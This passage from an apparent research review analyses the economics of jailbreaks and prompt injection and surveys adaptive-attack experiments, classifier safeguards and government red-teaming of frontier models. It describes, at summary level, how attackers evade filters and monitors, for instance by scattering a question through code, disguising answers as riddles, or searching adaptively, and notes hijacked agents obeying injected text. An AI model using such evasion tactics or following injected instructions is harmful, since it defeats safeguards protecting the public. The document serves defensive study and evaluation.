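A very small effort wins with probability of about rx/m, so it earns about grx/(mμ) and costs cx. Each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning, so if the first unit doesn't pay, none will. The attacker therefore stays away if

mμ ≥ gr/c.

Discovery and repair multiply, so doubling either one brings the defender equally close to this threshold.

In the main numerical example, the threshold is 4, m and μ are both 1 before any new spending, and the attacker wins half the time. If raising m by one costs at least 2 and raising μ by one costs at least 6, the defender should buy nothing. If discovery costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less, the defender should buy enough to deter the attack completely. At prices between these, it should buy some of one or both and accept that attacks will continue. The table gives an example of each outcome.

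| What the defender adds | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.50 |
| Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| Both, with attacks continuing | 33% | 0.20 |
| Enough to deter | 0% | 0 |

The times are in arbitrary units and include the cases in which the attacker loses the race. Majumdar and Chavan say they did not calibrate their numbers to real attacks, so the table illustrates how the choices differ, but a company can't use it to decide what to buy.

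The cheapest way to deter an attack is usually to combine discovery and repair. In another example, the threshold is 6.67, a unit of discovery costs 0.6, and a unit of repair costs 1.2. Reaching the threshold with discovery alone costs 3.40, while the best combination costs 2.58. The advantage of combining them grows with the threshold. If an attack becomes 100 times more profitable, a defender who improves both needs about ten times as much of each, whereas one who relies on discovery alone needs 100 times as much discovery.

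Better defence can also make attackers try harder. With a threshold of 16 and μ = 1, increasing m from 1 to 4 raises the attacker's effort from 3 to 4 but lowers their chance of success from 75% to 50%. A rise in attempted attacks therefore does not by itself show that a defence is getting worse.

### What faster repair can do

Majumdar and Chavan find that faster repair can make compromises shorter without making them rarer. This happens when attacks continue and the defender is paying for both discovery and repair. If repair gets cheaper, the defender buys more of it and spends less on discovery. The product mμ stays the same, and so does the chance of compromise. In one example, a defender who can buy only discovery and one who can buy both each have a 58% chance of compromise, but the average time compromised is 0.58 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

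The result depends on the defender cutting back on discovery. If discovery stays the same, faster repair makes an exploit less profitable, so the attacker searches less and succeeds less often. That is why adding repair alone lowers the chance of compromise from 50% to 36% in the table.

But repair only deters an attacker whose gains build up over time. This is a reasonable assumption for a hijacked agent that copies out a company's email until somebody notices. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions may need to work only once. If success is worth a lump sum G, paid immediately, the same reasoning gives the condition

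m ≥ Gr/c,

and repair drops out. For this sort of exploit, only searching before the attacker does will help.

Even when a defender can deter an attack, it may not want to pay for it. With repair speed fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence is the defender's best choice only if a unit of discovery costs no more than

Lc/(2gr),

where L is now the defender's loss per day of compromise. A developer that bears a tenth of the total harm will therefore stop short of deterrence unless discovery is ten times cheaper than it would need to be for a developer that bore all of it. Making developers liable for more of the harm would narrow that gap.

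### The attackers who want it most

How many attackers give up when costs rise depends on how much success is worth to them. Suppose the share of attackers who value success above G falls as G^(−a), and the least motivated attackers currently just break even. A tenfold rise in cost then leaves a fraction 10^(−a) of attackers. This removes 90% of them if a = 1, but only 68% if a = 0.5. Removing 99% takes a hundredfold rise in the first case and a ten-thousandfold rise in the second.

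The attackers who remain are the ones with the most to gain. Suppose a = 1 and valuations run from $1,000 to $1 billion. Raising the break-even point from $1,000 to $10,000 removes 90% of attackers, but the other 10% account for five sixths of the total value that attackers placed on success. If people spend in proportion to what they hope to gain, most of the money behind the attacks remains.

Researchers can measure the cost of an attack by paying people to break deployed models. The value of an attack to the attacker is much harder to learn, and nobody seems to have estimated it for people who want to cause mass casualties.

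Such people may not care about money at all. An extremist group might give everything it has for one success, in which case p × G exceeds C for almost any C. But the group can't spend more than it has, so a cost of $1 million would stop a group with $50,000 unless it found a cheaper route. That cost wouldn't stop a state, though a state might hold back because it fears retaliation or already has weapons of its own.

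The loss-to-gain ratio in Majumdar and Chavan's condition is also less favourable when the attacker is a terrorist. A thief may do a billion dollars of damage to collect a ransom of ten million, so deterrence costs little compared with the harm it prevents. A terrorist's gain is the harm itself, so greater potential damage makes deterrence both more valuable to the defender and more expensive.

Herley notes that attackers who don't want money often succeed as soon as they get access, because they don't need money mules. But an attacker who wants a weapon must still build and use it, which may cost far more than the jailbreak. That expense deters some people, but it also limits how much a better safeguard adds. If a plot costs $1 million and the jailbreak accounts for $10,000 of that, making the jailbreak ten times as expensive raises the cost of the plot by only 9%. To make a bigger difference,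 the safeguard would have to keep the plotters from getting the information at all, or delay and expose them enough to get them caught.

### Exploits that attackers share or sell

The condition p × G > C treats each attacker separately, but one attacker can pay for the search and many can use the result. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and is worth $5,000 to any one user. Nobody would search for it just to use it themselves, but someone who could sell it to 30 people at $4,000 each would make a $20,000 profit.

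Criminals already trade attacks on conventional software in this way. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market where members can buy attack technology and services. When a jailbreak circulates free on online forums, the next user has almost no searching to do, which is close to the zero-cost case in which Herley's condition rules out no attackers.

Selling an exploit widely has drawbacks. Herley observes that large-scale attacks are very visible, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. A seller with many customers is likely to lose the exploit sooner, because any of them may use it carelessly or report it. Fast repair then becomes a deterrent again. A jailbreak that brings in $2,000 a day earns $200,000 if the provider takes 100 days to fix it, but only $20,000 if the provider takes ten. If finding the jailbreak costs $100,000, it is worth finding only when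 the provider takes 100 days.

A seller could avoid this by finding one rich customer who will keep the exploit secret. Faster repair may therefore greatly reduce the public trade in jailbreaks but have very little effect on private sales to the most dangerous buyers.

### When AI makes the search cheaper

Many of the reassuring calculations depend on human labour being expensive. Florêncio and Herley thought it impractical for a criminal to read through 1,000 stolen Facebook accounts for hints about the owners' bank usernames. A language model can do that reading. In the dog's-name example, if a model raised the chance of finding the dog's name from 1% to 10%, and did the same for the bank username, the attack would open one account in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

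Cheaper searching also makes small targets worth attacking. Vauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues. In the model, an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. An attacker who can make $20 from each of a program's 1,000 users can bring in $20,000, so the exploit is worth developing if it costs $5,000 but not if it costs $100,000. Lower costs could also make it worthwhile to attack the many specialised AI agents that companies build for a few customers each.

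Developers can also use AI to search. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, making the attacker's search ten times more productive raises the deterrence threshold tenfold. If discovery also costs the defender a tenth as much, and nothing else changes, including repair speed, full deterrence remains the best choice under the same conditions as before. But the defender has to buy about ten times as much discovery, and has to do it before attackers get the same tools. A large AI company can probably manage that, but a small supplier whose product was safe because nobody thought it worth attacking may have no testers.

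## Experiments in which attackers adapt to the defence

The economic models depend on how quickly an attacker can find a way in. Experiments can measure this for a particular defence, but only if the experimenters let the attacker adapt. Many experiments instead replay a fixed list of old attacks, which a developer can block without making new attacks harder to find.

### The precedent of image classifiers

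Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. An attacker finds such changes by computing the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the classifier's error, and nudging the pixels accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. For instance, a defence might round pixel values so that tiny nudges seem to have no effect. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by treating the rounding as a smooth function.

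Designers then began testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took 13 defences that had been tested this way and got around all of them. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tuned to its target defence.

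### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers who moved on to language models largely went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. The team includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

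Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters.

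The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats the input as hostile. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, those calls probably came from injected text.

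All the attackers repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. One method used gradients. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack, running 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item. A third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

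The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against 10 of the 12 defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, was 96%, up from a reported 2%, and against Circuit Breakers it was 100%. It was lower against PIGuard, at 71%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The table shows how seven of the defences performed with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks.

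| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries when search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
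| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Some of these defences made the attacker work harder. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries, to 46, but that is very few for a program. The agent also completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard.

The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the undefended model safe. Adaptive search broke the undefended model 75% of the time and the defended versions between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they predict that running several searches in parallel would raise these rates too.

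As a group, people did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded. This compares a single run of the program with the combined results of up to several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

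Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON made success about 28 times rarer per attempt, but the contestants as a group still succeeded.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences with adapted attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each. Without any defence, only 9% of the original attacks had succeeded against one of the two agents tested, which was built on a version of Meta's Llama 3. A trained detector that caught 61% of the original attacks caught just 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. But both models were small, there were only 100 test cases, and the attackers could read the weights of the agents and the detectors,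 which outsiders can't do with a closed product.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An adaptive attacker both makes more attempts and learns from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the two effects. In its benchmark, one language model attacks another in 21 simulated tasks, such as using a forged score to get a paper accepted by a model that reviews scientific papers. After each failure, the attacker sees the defender's reply and tries again, for up to 15 rounds, while the defender starts afresh each round.

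Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. If only the first round counts, attacks succeeded against the three defenders in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of contests. By round 15, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a slightly higher range, Jain and colleagues reporting 8.3% to 19.0% there.)

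On three of the tasks, an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 with the same limit of 15 attempts. Applying the formula for independent attempts to the first attacker's measured success rate would have badly underestimated the second attacker's success.

Memory helps the defender too. In another set of contests, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. A real attacker could avoid this by opening a new session, unless the provider linked the sessions.

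The size of the jump from the first round to the fifteenth partly reflects the test's design. Jain and colleagues revised the tasks so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, and most combinations of task, attacker and defender had only five contests. Six of the 21 tasks in the main experiment were never broken.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. In that study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% over several turns. It rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The extra turns can't have caused that fall, because an attacker can always stop after the first. The two tests probably used different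 attacks and requests, so the increases are hard to interpret too. The tests also counted hate speech and profanity, and they left out the filters that surround a deployed product.

### Can a model do the attacking?

Automated search did so well against most of the 12 defences that Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks needed a human now looks too strong. Hagendorff and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, went further and had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, conduct whole conversations with their targets. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. A later revision of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) gives their overall success rate as 97.14%. This figure is for the four attackers combined, so it isn't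 the chance that any one of them breaks a given model.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This would favour developers who keep their best model private and use it for red teaming. The advantage shrinks once they release the model, because attackers can then use it too, if it doesn't refuse.

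Specialised training may also make up for an attacker's lack of general ability. The same survey describes attacker models with only about a billion parameters that were trained by reinforcement learning and jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues used attacks that imitate human red teamers, so their curve may not apply to a small model trained only for jailbreaking.

Developers who red team with automated attackers may need more than one. Jain and colleagues' three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem requires every attack to have some minimum chance of discovery, and using several different kinds of attacker is one way to raise that chance for obscure attacks.

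### Larger models and longer reasoning

Better models might become robust without any special effort. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk on research at the non-profit FAR.AI, reports experiments with models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had to classify text, such as spam or not spam, and the attacker could only add words at the end. On the spam task, attack success fell from about 90% for the smallest model to 10% for the largest. Other tasks showed little trend.

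Using more computing power for the attack had a steadier effect. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of success by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were four, an attack that started with a 1% chance of success would reach about 4% with ten times the computing power, 14% with 100 times and 39% with 1,000 times. Attacks on larger models started with a lower chance of success, and the factor was smaller.

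Gleave's team also tried adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked the model and added the attacks to its training data. Doubling the computing power used for this training doubled the amount an attacker needed for the same success rate. But the defender had to use orders of magnitude more computing power than the attacker, and Gleave concludes that attackers have the advantage.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while each attacker has to search for an attack separately. If a developer uses 1,000 times as much computing power as one attacker but faces 5,000 of them, the attackers together use five times as much as the developer. The defender would lose this advantage if attackers shared what they found, because one attacker's search could then serve everyone. A related paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024),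 warns that experiments with a fixed amount of computing power support only limited conclusions, since either side could use more.

Providers can also defend reasoning models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In many cases the share of successful attacks tended towards zero as the models did more reasoning, even though nobody had trained them against those attacks. There were important exceptions. In Cisco's test, the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on.

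Extra reasoning seems to help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that a model can use extra reasoning to apply its safety instructions only if it first recognises the parts of an attack as similar to its training data. Adversarial training makes such recognition more likely, so the two defences may work better together than separately.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. They note that hiding the steps may not be enough, because attackers have ways of extracting them and some models call tools while they reason. A provider also has to pay for the extra reasoning on harmless requests unless it can identify the suspicious ones first.

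### How success grows with the number of attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying random variations of a prompt until one works. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. Suppose 100 attempts succeed on 20% of harmful requests and b is 0.3. The formula then predicts 45% after 1,000 attempts, 67% after 10,000 and 82% after 100,000. With the fit, they could forecast results using a tenth as many samples.

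This growth is slower than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, and 100 attempts succeeded on 20% of them, 1,000 attempts would succeed on 89%. But some requests are much easier than others, so the easy ones succeed early and progress slows as the attacker is left with the hard ones. This helps the defender somewhat, although the fitted curve never levels off below 100%.

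*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve, reporting that success does not follow a clean power law. Some researchers had seen the curve steepen at large numbers of attempts, but the paper finds this consistent with the limited size of the test sets. In a set of 100 requests, one must be the hardest, and once all the others have succeeded, the chance that it keeps failing shrinks exponentially with further attempts. A larger set would probably contain a harder request still. Extending the curve from thousands of attempts to millions is therefore risky.

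*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. If the prompt is always the same and the model always gives its most likely answer, 10,000 attempts amount to one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by N. A low value would mean that an apparently long and unsuccessful attack had hardly tested the defence.

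### Does a jailbroken model lose ability?

A jailbreak may get an answer out of a model and make the answer worse in the process. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without having to judge weapon instructions. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models, and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of accuracy lost:

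(accuracy without refusal training or jailbreak − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without either.

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbreak reduces this to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 90% of its accuracy on primary-school maths under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden answers reduced accuracy only a little, but this attack worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The tax was generally no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones. Two of the attacks got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and no attack on that model had a tax above 26%.

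By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks weaken stronger models less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

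Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a code, and a stronger model is better at decoding it. An attack that rewrites the prompt may instead distract or confuse the model in ways that extra ability doesn't fix. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would. And they studied newer models from a different company, so the results for Llama may not apply to those models.

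The average loss of model ability across attacks matters less than the loss under the best attack that gets past the filters. A code that evaded Anthropic's filters in 52% to 92% of tests, depending on the model, reduced the model's ability by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded them in 92% to 100% of tests and reduced ability by less than 5%. A well-resourced attacker who can use that method therefore loses almost none of the model's ability, while someone who has only the codes still faces the larger loss.

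The tax may be heavier on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with the model acting as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Errors can accumulate across steps. If a model gets each of a task's 20 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. Reducing the success rate of each step by 7.7% lowers that to 7%. An attacker who can check each step and ask again would lose much less, but a novice may not be able to tell which steps are wrong.

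### From an experiment to a deployed system

In many of the AgentDojo examples, the hijacked agent only sends a simulated email with the text "Hey, how is it going?". This is still a failure, because the agent followed a stranger's instructions, but the damage from a similar failure in practice would depend on what the agent had permission to do. Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions and assumed the results would carry over to harmful ones. None of the experiments tested whether anyone could use a jailbroken answer to build a weapon.

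Deployed systems may also be stronger than the defences in these experiments. Nasr and colleagues didn't test designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Combining several filters didn't stop their attacks, but anybody can study nearly all the filters they tested. Large providers add unpublished filters and monitor accounts.

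Monitoring works best against attackers who need many attempts. The 0.4% success rate in the MELON challenge implies an average of 250 attempts per success. If a provider had a 2% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who made 250 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed. For an attacker who needed only 46, the median for PIGuard in the table, the chance would be about 39%.

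To avoid being noticed, an attacker could practise on another model first. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying successful attacks, which worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on a different model only 12% of the time. However, attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, so an attacker who practises on a harder target may do much better than the 12% average.

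Keeping a defence secret may help, though probably not for long. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when given no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when given full details. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the design, because people can leak it or work it out from how the system behaves. Their results are therefore better evidence about what happens after a defence becomes known than about how long a provider can keep it secret.

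## Tests of the safeguards on deployed models

Companies keep many details of their strongest safeguards secret, so outsiders mostly learn how well the safeguards work by attacking the products. Anthropic pays people to attack its filters, the UK government employs a team to attack leading models, and the non-profit FAR.AI ranks models by how cheaply it can break them. By the end of 2025 the UK team had broken every model it had tried. But experts now need hours or weeks to break the best-protected models, whereas some models once took minutes.

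### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers, smaller language models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow, and a language model uses it to generate a very large number of example prompts and answers. The developers vary these examples to make the classifiers harder to fool, and add many harmless ones so that the classifiers don't block ordinary questions. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate more examples.

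The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway, which stopped many known universal jailbreaks. The first looked for prompts designed to get around the second. The system held up well in thousands of hours of red teaming, but it added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of real users' requests.

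Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept attacking this design and found two weaknesses, which they report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through something innocuous, such as a long computer program, and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also get the model to answer in riddles or use substitute names, which looked innocuous to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. These tricks made the model less capable, by varying amounts. Under two attacks that combined scattered questions with disguised answers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

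Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it to pass on only the suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe therefore needs very little extra computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

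Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can call the opening harmless without penalty. They also average its score over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from setting off an alarm. If the probe is suspicious, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, the system consults the second classifier and combines the scores:

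final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic tested each version by offering bounties for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it covered at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that got more than five such answers was a "high-risk vulnerability". The table gives the results, with the older design's compute use set to 100.

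| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

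The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. One of them found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and nobody got all eight answers. The system takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000.

The final system clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break is fairly weak. If it were only as robust as the two classifiers in sequence, and attempts were independent, there would be about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even for the older design, the chance would be about 12%. Most of the fall in over-refusal did not come from the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of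 only 0.073%.

A bounty also tests safeguards only against the people who enter it. Participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models and often works with their developers to fix what it finds. Its red team measures progress by how long it takes to break a model. Davies (2025), who leads the team, calls this "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. The team broke one model in about ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it, but took more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference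 that applies only to certain categories of malicious request.

On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours for their latest models. Davies attributes the progress much more to spending on classifiers and targeted training than to models becoming more intelligent.

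He supports this with data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted the contestants. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 anonymised models, in what appears to be the same competition. The attacks produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

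That is about one success in 29 attempts, but this average isn't a reliable estimate of a newcomer's odds. Contestants may reuse an attack that works, which raises the average, while their failures before finding it lower the average. It is more informative that every model was successfully attacked, because many people could try different ideas on each one.

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, even when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem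 prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

Safeguards probably improved between 2025 and 2026, even though the time attackers needed fell from seven hours to six. The two figures are hard to compare because the later one is for hacking, and companies had concentrated on biology first. The attackers also had better tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that it described as producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attack later got past Anthropic's filters in more than nine tests out of ten.

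### The newest models

AISI does not seem to have published how long it takes to break the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or of the latest Claude models. In its published test of Astra, AISI examined whether the model carries out attacks that nobody requested. The main figures on resistance to jailbreaks come from OpenAI itself.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The choice of prompts may account for part of that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in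 training. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers over several turns and reports an improvement.

These tests leave out the classifiers around the deployed model, so they understate the whole system's protection and can't show how long an expert would need to get through it.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its automated tests, up from 96.23%. That cuts the failure rate per query by a factor of about 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 19% of the time, compared with 98% before. With 1,000 tries, that chance rises to about 88%, so the improvement helps most when something else limits the number of tries.

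When classifiers detect a hacking request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026). An attacker who gets past Fable 5's refusals but not the classifiers therefore gets help only from a weaker model.

Safeguards this broad also flag harmless questions. When Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system switched him to Opus because it classified the question as biology. Developers can reduce this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark for the newer Opus 5, down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness.

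### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies are hard to compare when each tests its own models in its own way. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026.

The team began with 67 known techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of the 67, 23 embed a harmful request in a larger task, 21 add something such as a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

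The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions with few legitimate uses, and outside experts reviewed these questions. The rest stated a harmful purpose.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team used a three-stage filter. A combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then half of another 24, and finally 75% of all 72. A combination that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

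| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
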